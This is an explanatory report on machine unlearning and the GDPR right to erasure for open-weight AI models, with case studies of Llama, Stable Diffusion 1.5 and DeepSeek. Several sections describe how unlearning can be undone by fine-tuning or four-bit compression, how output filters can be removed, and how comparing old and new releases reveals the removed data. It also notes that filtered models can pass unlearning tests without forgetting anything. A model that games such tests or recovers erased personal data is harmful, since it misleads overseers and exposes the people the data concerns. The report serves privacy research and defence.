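Each step lowers the probability the model gives to the words of the forum post. It is hard to know when to stop, because the error has no upper limit. The error is about 4.6 when the model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 1%, 9.2 at 0.01% and 20.7 at one in a billion. The steps stay large even after the model has practically stopped producing the word, and each one changes weights that the model uses for everything else.

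Zhang and colleagues call the result "catastrophic collapse". In their tests, the model at first became more like one retrained without the data. The resemblance soon weakened, the model's general usefulness fell to zero, and it began to produce gibberish.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only the rejected answer, which here is the one to forget. If *p* is the probability that the current model gives this answer and *p*₀ the probability that the original model gave it, the training software minimises:

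*L*(NPO) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

The average runs over the forget set, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. Each step points the same way as in gradient ascent, but its size is multiplied by

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where *r* = *p*/*p*₀

At the start *r* is 1, so the step is full size. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. The software therefore does little more to suppress an answer once the model has become unlikely to give it. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

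*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that, with NPO, the developer does not have to specify a replacement answer. This avoids training a false diagnosis into the model, but the model may still generate one.

Developers usually combine either method with ordinary training on some of the retain set, to protect the model's other abilities. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to August 2026, describes an NPO experiment that varied the weight given to the retain set. Increasing the weight at first improved both forgetting and general performance, but beyond a certain point it made forgetting worse.

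### TOFU and MUSE

A benchmark for unlearning ideally compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. TOFU, released in 2024, makes this practical by using invented people. Its 4,000 questions and answers cover 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

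The comparison uses a "truth ratio", which compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded correct one. A statistical test then compares the two models' truth ratios across the forgotten questions, and the resulting p-value is called forget quality. A value near zero means the models clearly differ, and a high value means the test found no clear difference. A second score, model utility, combines nine measures of what the model can still do.

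Zhang and colleagues report that earlier methods struggled to forget even 10% of the TOFU data, while variants of NPO gave reasonable results when forgetting 50% or more. This is a large improvement, but TOFU is easier than a real erasure request. The model learns about TOFU's fictional authors in a short final stage of training, just before the researchers try to remove that information, and no other text mentions them. The model would have learned the woman's diagnosis during its main training run, along with anything else the web contained about her.

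A model can also pass such tests without forgetting anything. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) added a filter that replaced a model's answers about the authors it was meant to forget with a fixed response. In its Harry Potter tests, the paper counted Llama 2's claim never to have heard of Hagrid as correct unlearning. These results are useful for a hosted service, but they don't show whether the weights have changed.

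MUSE, also from 2024, uses news articles and books, including the Harry Potter series. It tests for six things:

- whether the model repeats removed text word for word;
- whether it still knows the facts in that text;
- whether someone can tell that the text was once in the training data;
- how well the model performs on everything else;
- how the method copes with larger amounts of data;
- how it copes with one request after another.

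The third test, privacy, can change which method looks best. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU that included gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. This method suppressed the forgotten answers strongly but scored badly on privacy. When the researchers left privacy out of the overall score, it ranked above the other methods. It scored badly on privacy because suppressing an answer too strongly can reveal that it was removed. A model that had never seen the forum post might assign "epilepsy" a probability of 0.1% after the woman's name. If the unlearned model assigns it one in a billion, but assigns other illnesses ordinary probabilities, someone has evidently tried to remove it.

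### Steering the model's activations

Newer methods examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which change with each prompt even though the weights stay the same.

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, record the activations when a model is about to give a memorised answer and when it is about to answer "I don't know". The average difference between them gives a direction, and when the model runs, extra software shifts its activations along that direction towards "I don't know":

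*h* → *h* + α*Mh*

Here *h* is the list of activations at the end of the question. The software adds the same correction at every position in the prompt, and α sets its strength. The researchers construct the matrix *M* so that *Mh* is close to zero for questions the model should still answer, so those answers barely change. The method needs no further training. On TOFU and MUSE, it matched or beat established methods at forgetting, with almost no loss of general performance.

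Nullify doesn't change the weights. A provider can apply it to a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. For erasure from an open-weight model, it offers no more than an output filter, and the CNIL doubts that filters are adequate for such models.

Other methods write a similar change into the weights. RMU, which researchers developed mainly to remove hazardous knowledge, trains the model so that the material to be forgotten produces activations pointing in a random direction. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real people. Its method finds the pattern of activations associated with a person and suppresses it while the model runs. The original model then learns to imitate this suppressed version, a process called distillation. It does so through an adapter, a small set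 of extra weights added to the originals.

Their tests come closer to the woman's situation than TOFU does. The researchers tried to recover information about the removed people through descriptions, aliases, related facts and other languages, often without using the person's name. With Llama 3.1 8B, recovery succeeded 63.89% of the time before unlearning and 20.15% afterwards. Four other methods left it between 54% and 75%, and with three of them recovery succeeded more often than before unlearning. None of the four was designed to withstand these tests.

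Mahmood and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to words associated with the person, whether or not it produced them. After unlearning, a smaller Llama model never named the target in its answers, so a test of the answers alone would have counted the unlearning as a success. But the model gave those words about three times as much probability as it had before unlearning.

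A fall from 64% to 20% is progress, but it would not make a model anonymous under the EDPB's test, which requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person. The researchers do not claim to guarantee irreversible deletion. If the developer publicly released the adapter as a separate file, users could leave it out, so the developer would have to merge it into the weights and publish only the merged version.

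Other work tries to change fewer weights. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (Anjarlekar and Pombra, 2026) scores each weight by how strongly it affects the error on the forget set compared with the retain set. It adds random noise to the highest-scoring weights, then fine-tunes them with a method such as NPO. Xu and colleagues describe PISCES, which edits the directions in a model's weights that correspond to a particular concept. PISCES withstood later retraining better than the methods its developers compared it with, but it leaves the attention layers, a major part of the network, unchanged.

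### What returns after retraining or compression

Whether unlearning withstands later retraining matters much more once the weights are public. The provider of a hosted model controls its further training, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and many do so for reasons unrelated to the removed data. From 2024 onwards, researchers tested whether apparently forgotten knowledge would return after such changes. Xu and colleagues conclude from this work that both further training and compression can reverse apparently successful unlearning.

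Such tests are easy to misread. If a cleaned model gives the woman's diagnosis after being fine-tuned on her forum post, it may have relearned the diagnosis from the post. The person fine-tuning it also learned nothing new, since they already had the post. The result is worrying when the model recovers a fact that the new training data did not contain. Fine-tuning on a few other posts about the woman, or from the same forum, might bring back a diagnosis that unlearning had only made harder to extract.

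Researchers therefore need a control, a model that never saw the removed data but gets the same further training. If only the cleaned model then produces the diagnosis, some trace of it probably survived in the weights. Xu and colleagues also cite work showing that certain attacks on a model's inputs can make it produce strings it never learned, so some reported recoveries may be false alarms.

Rounding is the likely reason compression can undo unlearning. Unlearning methods try to change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other abilities. Suppose unlearning lowers one weight from 0.31 to 0.27. A four-bit format has only 16 possible values, and if they are spaced 0.1 apart, both numbers become 0.3. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as it would have been without unlearning. Larger changes to the weights would survive rounding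 better, but they would also do more damage to the model's other abilities.

Four-bit compression is common, and in Staufer's tests it barely affected the personal facts in a model. A firm could therefore download a properly cleaned model, compress it to save money, and restore the woman's diagnosis without knowing it had been removed.

Some methods now train models to resist recovery of the removed knowledge. One example in the survey alternates between finding changes to a model's activations that bring the knowledge back and training the model to resist those changes. This takes more computation and protects mainly against the kinds of recovery the developer thought to include. Xu and colleagues find that studies commonly test whether the model forgets the target and remains useful, but far fewer test it again after later updates. Other people make those updates to an open-weight model,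 so a developer should at least fine-tune and compress its own cleaned model and test it again before telling anyone that their data is gone.

### Removal, suppression and legal duty

Bogen and colleagues think much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using one word for different aims. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the weights. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely. Compliance with a legal duty is a separate matter that depends on what the particular law requires. The 37 authors include computer scientists and lawyers, several of them from Google and Microsoft.

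They argue first that suppressing information does not remove it. A model can stop giving an answer while the information stays in its weights, as the Russian question about Harry Potter showed. If a law requires a developer to remove the data itself, suppression would probably not be enough.

They also argue that removing data does not suppress related outputs. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something very like him because its training data included people's own photographs of the character. Their privacy example again involves inference. A model retrained without one person's data can still infer that person's state of health from facts in the prompt and from what it learned about similar people.

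Even with exact unlearning, the developer must decide what belongs in the forget set. Someone who asks to have their photographs removed might mean only portraits, or also family photographs and pictures in which they appear in the background. The developer faces the same question with the forum post, because the woman's cousin wrote it and may also have described his own life.

The two aims can even conflict. To block answers about the woman's epilepsy, a filter may have to store her name and her diagnosis, which is the information she wanted erased.

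Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment in which the CJEU required Google to stop listing certain results for searches on a person's name, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. They take this as a sign that suppression may sometimes satisfy the right to be forgotten. They doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full compliance, and want policymakers to ask for reasonable best efforts instead.

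That is sensible for a hosted model, where the provider controls every answer, much as Google controls its results page. It is less convincing for published weights, because nobody has to go through the developer to use a downloaded model. Users can leave out a filter, and fine-tuning may undo suppression trained into the weights. An open-weight developer therefore needs something much closer to removal, which is harder to achieve than suppression.

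The line between them may be less sharp than Bogen and colleagues suggest. Mahmood and colleagues reduced indirect recovery as well as direct answers, which is more than a simple refusal would do. X reports that other researchers, writing in 2026, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified training data and use other words for suppression, editing and refusal. That would help people like the woman, because a developer could no longer tell her that it had "unlearned" her data when it had only trained the model not to mention it.

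### Comparing the old and new versions

The warning from Graßhoff and colleagues about corrected releases applies even when the removal succeeds. A stranger has no reason to ask a large model about the woman, but the differences between the old and new versions show where to look. Xu and colleagues report that such comparisons have revealed both what developers removed and traces of private data that remained. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* deals with the related risk that someone could work out which questions a developer had trained a model to forget.

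More precise unlearning may make this worse. If a method changes only what the model has stored about the woman, almost every difference between the versions concerns her. Exact unlearning doesn't protect her either, because the old version still contains the diagnosis.

A developer can make the comparison less informative by combining many removals and other training in one release, because one person's data is then harder to pick out among thousands of unrelated changes. Waiting for a combined release leaves the woman's diagnosis in the current version for longer, although on a hosted model a filter could block it in the meantime. The provider of a hosted model can also withdraw the old version when it introduces the new one, which prevents new comparisons unless someone has kept the old answers.

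An open-weight developer cannot withdraw the copies people already have, so it has to weigh how much a corrected version would help the woman against the attention it might draw to her. If her diagnosis is easy to extract from the old weights, releasing a corrected version is probably worth the risk. If only a skilled attacker who already suspected something could extract it, a release that removed only her data could leave her more exposed. A developer that removes the data before first publishing the weights avoids this choice, because the public has no earlier version to compare.

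## Llama: notifying downloaders and tracing derived models

By March 2025, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, which makes copies held by others a large-scale problem for the company.

The following month, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, and on their conversations with its chatbot. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) lists Llama among the models that could be trained on the data. If the cousin had written about the woman's epilepsy on a public Facebook profile instead of a forum, the post could have ended up in the training data for weights that anyone can download.

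### The Cologne ruling

Meta had planned to start the training in June 2024, but postponed it after Ireland's data protection authority and others raised concerns. The Irish authority then asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models. Meta later presented a revised plan, which included a right to object and the removal of some identifying details. The authority did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

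On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction sought by the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court made only a summary assessment, in which Meta had to show that its account of the facts was more likely true than not.

The court relied heavily on the objection form. Users had about six weeks before training began to make their posts private or to object, and the court found the form simple enough for an average user. But it acknowledged that schools, businesses and other institutions could not object for their accounts, and that only the account holder could keep a post about someone else out of the training data.

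The woman falls into the second gap, since only her cousin could have used the form. The court accepted that she would not have "manifestly made public" her health data, because someone else posted it. But it held that the ban on processing sensitive data would apply only once she asked for her data to be removed from the post or the training dataset, an idea it took from the CJEU's 2019 ruling on search engines. A person who doesn't know about the post cannot make that request. The judges were not entirely sure of this reading, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, and left open a referral to the CJEU in any full proceedings.

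The court began close to Hamburg's position on memorisation, reasoning that an AI system is not an archive and usually consists only of parameters for calculating probabilities. But it treated memorisation as a legally relevant risk, because the model might reconstruct personal data and output it to an unforeseeable number of users. It thought that information appearing only once would probably get lost in the mass of training data. That is a fair assumption about most posts, but it may not hold for a particular one.

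The court also accepted that the limited scope for deleting data after training called a central right into question. Meta said at the hearing that it would stop using such data in later training, so the information would gradually fade. The consumer organisation did not seriously contest this, and the court concluded that the danger of irreversible harm was at least smaller.

Memorised data can fade from the WhatsApp chatbot because Meta replaces the model behind it, but a downloaded Llama model keeps whatever it had memorised on the day of the download. At the hearing, the Hamburg commissioner distinguished between using posts to improve an existing service and using them to develop standalone models open to everyone. The court cited this distinction when it found that users could not have expected AI training on anything they posted before 26 June 2024. It still allowed training on those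 older posts, partly because users could object.

Meta started training on 27 May. The Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had opened its own urgent procedure to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It dropped the procedure the day training began. Digital Policy Alert reports that the commissioner wanted a consistent European approach and pointed to a planned evaluation by the EU's authorities. The Cologne judgment is final on the injunction, but heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring a full case. The Hamburg commissioner expected the dispute to reach the CJEU, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*.

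The hearing may also have led HmbBfDI to change its position. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority expressly gave up its view that language models contain no personal data. That view is the best-known argument for keeping weights outside the GDPR.

Barczentewicz defends the arrangement in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*. He argues that an unconditional right to object before training, without a duty to delete trained models, is a proportionate reading of the GDPR, and that a stricter reading would effectively ban the technology. With open weights, though, an objection fully works only before training, and the woman had no access to the form.

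Llama 4, the newest generation at the time, came out in April 2025, before Meta began collecting posts under this plan. The Llama weights already in circulation therefore cannot contain those posts, though they can contain anything Meta took from the rest of the web.

### Three kinds of distribution

Meta's obligations for copies held elsewhere depend on how it supplied them. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish between offering a model as a service, giving it to particular third parties, and making it public. Meta does all three. It runs its own chatbot, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offer its newest open model through APIs, and four platforms where anyone can download it.

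To erase data from its own chatbot, Meta only has to change the model on its own servers. Under Article 19, it would also have to report an erasure to each of the 11 named companies, since writing to so few would hardly take disproportionate effort. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, 11 corrected copies would total about nine terabytes. But a list of recipients is reliable only while none of them shares the weights, and the first LLaMA leaked in 2023 after Meta gave it to selected researchers.

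Article 17(2) covers the public downloads and requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending a corrected version for each of a billion downloads would require transferring 16 million terabytes.

But Article 17(2) asks only for information, and a notice takes up a few kilobytes. A billion downloads also means far fewer than a billion downloaders, since one company's servers may fetch the same file again and again. The real obstacle is that Meta doesn't know where to send the notice. It can still reach some of the people who matter:

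- it can put a notice on every official download page;
- it can write to the hosting companies and ask them to tell their customers;
- it can email anyone who left an address when downloading;
- it can contact the publishers of the most popular derivative models.

None of this would cost much for a company of Meta's size. Meta cannot reach everyone, but the provision never required that, so this is a poor reason not to contact the people it can reach.

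Wording the notice is harder. Naming a woman whose epilepsy Llama may reveal would disclose her diagnosis to thousands of strangers, but without her name downloaders would have nothing to filter or test for. The safest option would be to ask downloaders only to replace one version of the model with another, which assumes that Meta has a corrected version.

Someone who wants a correction instead of erasure has a weaker claim, because, as Graßhoff and colleagues point out, no duty comparable to Article 17(2) exists for rectification. If Llama attributed the wrong illness to the woman, she might do better to demand erasure of the false statement than to ask Meta to correct it.

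The German digital policy association D64 (2025) argues that publishing a model puts it permanently beyond control and makes later erasure requests effectively impossible. It wants stricter checks before release, including proof of differential privacy. D64 is right about the full set of copies but too pessimistic about individual ones, because a company in the EU that runs Llama in a product can be contacted, answers to a regulator and has its own legal duties.

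### Models in the dark

Many of those companies run a model derived from Llama rather than Llama itself. Graßhoff and colleagues adapted their phrase "models in the dark" from "army in the dark", a Persian expression for contributors whom nobody sees or credits. In their example, developers turn a general model into a text summariser and a speech-to-text tool, which other developers build into an email service, a customer support agent and a social network. With each derivative, another organisation holds any personal data the derivative has inherited.

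How much a derivative inherits depends on how its developer made it. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and adds a change:

*w*(derivative) = *w*(Llama) + Δ

The change Δ reflects the new training data, which might be a few thousand customer emails. Training on those emails may happen to weaken the model's recall of the woman's diagnosis, but nothing in them directs the training to remove it. Some developers publish Δ as a separate adapter and leave the original weights unchanged, so the derivative contains everything Llama does.

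Merging combines two models built from the same original, often by averaging their weights. If both models still contain the diagnosis Llama memorised, the merged model probably does too. If only one does, averaging may weaken it until no one can extract it, but only a test would show this. Staufer found that compressing a model to four bits leaves most personal facts in place.

Distillation, by contrast, trains a new model on an old model's outputs without copying its weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model, from Muse Spark. If Muse Spark had memorised the diagnosis but none of the outputs used to train Glimmer mentioned the woman, Glimmer would have no obvious way to learn it from them.

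The woman can begin her search anywhere in such a chain. If she writes to the company that runs the support agent, it may fix its own copy and leave the summariser, Llama and every other descendant unchanged. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that erasure might sometimes work better further down the chain, for example when the original developer lacks the resources. They also suggest that standard procedures, which do not exist yet, could help the parties agree on who should erase the data.

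### What Genmod can trace

Genmod, the CNIL's map of open-weight models, is meant to make these chains visible. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) describes how the CNIL planned it. Hugging Face publishes a table of all the models and datasets on its platform, with details such as the author, publication date, licence and number of downloads. The CNIL uses this information to link models into a family tree. A user can pick a model and look up the models it came from or the models derived from it.

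The reasoning behind the tree is that if a model is trained on a dataset containing personal data, any model built from it, directly or through other models, is likely to contain that data too. This makes good sense for adapters and lightly fine-tuned models, but less for distilled or heavily merged ones.

The CNIL released Genmod in November 2025 and updated it in August 2026. It now refreshes the data every week, and a search through every generation takes about 20 seconds on average. Results appear in order of downloads. The CNIL mentions Llama as a model that can have many derivatives, but doesn't say how many any version has.

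Sorting a model's descendants by downloads is useful for erasure. Suppose a Llama model has 2,000 listed descendants and the 40 most popular account for 90% of the downloads. Meta could write to the publishers of those 40 and cover most of the use that the platform records. Sorting may also affect Meta's legal duties, because the steps required under Article 17(2) depend partly on "available technology". Once a free tool can list a model's descendants in 20 seconds, a developer can hardly argue that it cannot find any of them.

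Genmod covers only Hugging Face. Its tree will not include a model that a bank fine-tunes from Llama for its own support desk and never uploads, or a version that someone customises and keeps on a cloud service. Even on Hugging Face, the links depend heavily on uploaders stating which model they started from. If an uploader leaves this out, through carelessness or secrecy, the tree can lose the connection to that model and everything derived from it.

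A model's place in the tree also doesn't show that it has retained anything. The woman can learn from Genmod which models to test, but someone still has to test them.

The tool itself contains personal data, because each row in the Hugging Face table refers to a user and some users are individuals. Berkouk and Charles told those users that they could object to the processing or have their data deleted. An uploader's objection or deletion request could leave a gap in the tree, which the CNIL built to help other people exercise the same right.

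### Who is responsible for a downloaded copy

Finding a copy helps the woman only if the person or company running it owes her something. Graßhoff and colleagues leave the legal roles to the individual case, but the GDPR's rules on scope allow a rough answer:

| Who runs the copy | Does the GDPR apply? | What the woman can demand |
|---|---|---|
| A company in the EU | Yes, if its copy contains her data | Erasure from that copy |
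| A developer outside the EU | If it targets people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there | The same in law, but hard to enforce |
| A person at home, for private purposes | No | Nothing from that person |
| The same person, after posting a modified version online | Probably | Erasure from the posted version |

A company in the EU that builds a public chatbot on Llama is itself a controller, so it cannot just refer the woman to Meta. It has no training files and cannot retrain Llama, but it can test her colleague's prompt, filter the chatbot's answers, switch to a corrected version if there is one, or stop using the model.

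A company may need to do less if it uses the same weights in a narrower product. Pesch notes that a transcription feature in a messaging app is far less likely to output personal training data than a publicly available language model. A company that rents access to Llama from a hosting service may still be the controller even though it never holds the weights, with the host acting as a processor on its instructions.

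Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a developer with no establishment in the EU if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, even free ones, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Under Recital 23, it is not enough that people in the EU can reach a website. A Brazilian company that sells a German-language chatbot for euros is covered, but a Brazilian student who uploads a fine-tuned Llama with an English description probably isn't, unless something else shows that the student intended it for people in the EU. Even where the GDPR applies, a French or German authority has little power over a developer with no office or assets in Europe.

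The woman has no claim under the GDPR against her colleague if the colleague downloads the weights out of curiosity and asks the model about her, because the household exemption applies. The exemption does not apply if the colleague does this for their employer. Article 17(2) also does not require Meta to inform home users, because it covers only other controllers. The exemption matters for very large models too, since Muse Spark Open can run on two high-end desktop Macs.

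The household exemption probably does not cover a hobbyist who uploads a Llama derivative that has memorised health data. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 case, a Swedish church volunteer had written about her colleagues on a personal web page and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The CJEU held that the exemption in the earlier data protection directive did not cover publishing personal data to an indefinite number of people.

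The exemption doesn't protect Meta either. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers that provide the means for private individuals to process personal data. The woman could hold Meta responsible for supplying the weights to her colleague, even though she has no claim against the colleague for using them.

### Updates and licences

Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like those in ordinary software. They name limited enforcement and bandwidth as obstacles, and know of no established technique for making model updates smaller. A file of weights cannot update itself, so the software that runs it would have to check for new versions, and Muse Spark Open works with at least seven such programs from different developers. A user who goes offline or switches the check off would keep the old weights. Many companies would do so because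 they don't want a product they have tested to change unexpectedly.

Derivatives are harder still. In principle, Meta could publish the difference between the old and new versions, and the maker of a derivative could add it:

*w*(corrected derivative) = *w*(derivative) + [*w*(new Llama) − *w*(old Llama)]

This might work after a small edit to the weights. It would fail after full retraining, because a new training run arrives at very different weights, and the old fine-tuning changes would no longer fit them. Full retraining is the most reliable way to remove the woman's data from Llama, but it can't be patched into derived models, so each maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version. A small difference file has another drawback, which is that it shows anyone who downloads it exactly which weights Meta changed.

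An easier option is to use the licence to require users to replace old versions on request. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) already sets terms for using, reproducing, distributing and modifying the model, so Meta could add such a clause to its next licence. The clause would probably work best on large companies with legal departments. It would have little effect on hobbyists, or on people who got the weights from someone else and never agreed to any terms. It also would not change the terms of copies that people already have.

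Some licences rule out making updates mandatory. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). The copyright permission in that standard open source licence is irrevocable, so Meta cannot later make it conditional on installing an update. Muse Spark Open is under Meta's own licence, which has some commercial restrictions and leaves more room for such terms.

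### Meta's policy since Llama

Meta's position on open weights has changed twice since the Cologne ruling. It first withheld the weights of Muse Spark, Llama's successor, which *Life After Llama* describes as a significant loss for developers. In August 2026 it announced a return to open-weight models and released Muse Glimmer (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

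Meta has only partly returned to open weights. It intends to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). AiSeek reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most capable models, partly for safety reasons, but plans to keep releasing powerful ones.

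When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it wrote that open weights carry their own considerations, and that it had given the model additional safety training and tested it for the most severe risks. The announcement doesn't mention personal data, erasure requests or a way to notify downloaders, or say whether the training data included the European posts that Meta began using in May 2025.

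## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DeepSeek: acting after release

In August 2024, the New York company Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most popular open-weight image generators. The model's training data had included images of child sexual abuse. The children in those images could not have consented to any use of them, and the images are illegal, so the case for erasure was much clearer than for a forum post about epilepsy.

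### Cleaning the dataset

The images came from LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion web links to captioned pictures. The German non-profit LAION published only the links, which developers used to download the pictures. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), mainly by comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from files), and found hundreds of abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view these images. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible".

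LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) stated that Article 17 of the GDPR required immediate deletion of the abuse material. Seven months later, the same authority concluded that the weights of language models hold no personal data. If that reasoning also applies to image models, the duty to erase did not extend to the weights of models trained on the dataset.

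LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had compared its links and image hashes with lists from child protection organisations and Stanford, and removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 links reported by Stanford. Many of the other matched links had probably stopped working already. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children, although it could confirm this for only some of them.

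People with old copies needed to know what to delete, but a list of the deleted links would have helped others find abuse material. LAION dealt with this by removing about 65 million entries, most of them because an automated filter had marked them as likely to be explicit. Only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries was a suspected link, so comparing the two versions does very little to identify the suspected links.

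LAION now asks people to state their affiliation before downloading the dataset, but it can only urge holders of the original to delete or clean it. Thorn, a child safety organisation, found what appeared to be the original on Hugging Face in 2024 and reported it. Hugging Face then disabled access, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024).

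The records can also mislead people about which models used the old data. A Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned dataset lists several models as trained on it, but some of them were last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version existed. A reader could wrongly conclude that the removed links were not in those models' training data.

### Withdrawing the model

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, building on work by a university research group in Munich and using computing power from Stability AI. According to a Forbes report preserved in the AI Incident Database, Thiel called for any models built on it without proper safeguards to be withdrawn, but Runway's copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months.

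David Evan Harris and David Willner asked Hugging Face and Runway about Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, according to their article in IEEE Spectrum, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, and Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That explanation gave people with copies no reason to delete them.

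People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month. At that rate, there would have been about 50 million downloads in the eight months after the Stanford report, although many would have been repeats by the same servers.

The model also remained available elsewhere. Harris and Willner found it on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of derivative models. Civitai told them it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn found no sign of a similar removal from GitHub.

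A community copy appeared on Hugging Face within days of Runway removing the original. Its listing was last updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after the removal. When a user later asked on the site's forum for access to Runway's missing page, a reply pointed to a repository with the same content. The page for another re-upload, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to an archived file with the same hash as Runway's original. The cloud provider DeepInfra still had a page for running the model in September 2025.

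Downloads fell after Runway withdrew the model. Hugging Face listed 3.77 million downloads for the community copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025, and such figures normally cover the past month. The November figure is about 60% below the level just before the withdrawal. But the model was also getting old, and the uploader of one archived copy described it as several generations out of date, so the withdrawal can't explain the whole decline.

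The withdrawal seems to have had little effect on offenders who generate abuse images. In November 2024, Thorn reported that the most popular models for this purpose in the offender communities it studied were still versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult sexual content. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these versions, so no company could recall them.

Retraining the original model without the abuse images would not have stopped it from generating new ones either. Thorn explains that a model can produce such material by combining what it learned from adult content with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. Preventing this would require other changes to the training data as well, although erasing the children's images would still matter to the children.

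### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs a chatbot and publishes its models' weights. It released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that permits almost any use. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind the chatbot for information. They replied the next day that the GDPR did not apply to them, that they had not entered the Italian market, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

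The authority disagreed, because although the app was no longer in Italian app stores, existing users in Italy could still log in through the website. Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed an immediate "definitive limitation" on the companies' processing of the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. Its findings included a privacy policy available only in English, no clear legal basis for each use of data, and storage in China without the required safeguards.

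Berlin's data protection authority tried to act through the app stores. On 6 May 2025, it asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. When DeepSeek did not comply, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to a hosting service. She decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, according to The Edge Singapore.

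Apple and Google still had to decide whether to block the app. It was available in August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* argues that Article 16 is a weak basis for enforcing the GDPR, and that the GDPR's rules on international transfers do not apply to the app. If that is right, the transfer breach Berlin alleged did not occur, but this would not affect Italy's findings on privacy information and legal basis.

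Both authorities were mainly concerned with what users give the chatbot, such as questions and uploaded files. Neither asked DeepSeek to withdraw its weights. Datenschutz notizen noted in its report on the Italian order that the model and its code were freely available to use and modify. A company in Milan could run R1 on its own servers without sending anything to China, which would avoid the problem Berlin had raised.

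That would not help someone whose data was in R1's training set. If R1 had memorised the woman's diagnosis, she could ask the Milan company to erase it from its copy, but it would be harder to enforce a request against DeepSeek. Italy claimed jurisdiction because DeepSeek offered a service to people in Italy, and that reasoning may not extend to weights posted on an American platform for anyone to download.

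### The LLaMA leak

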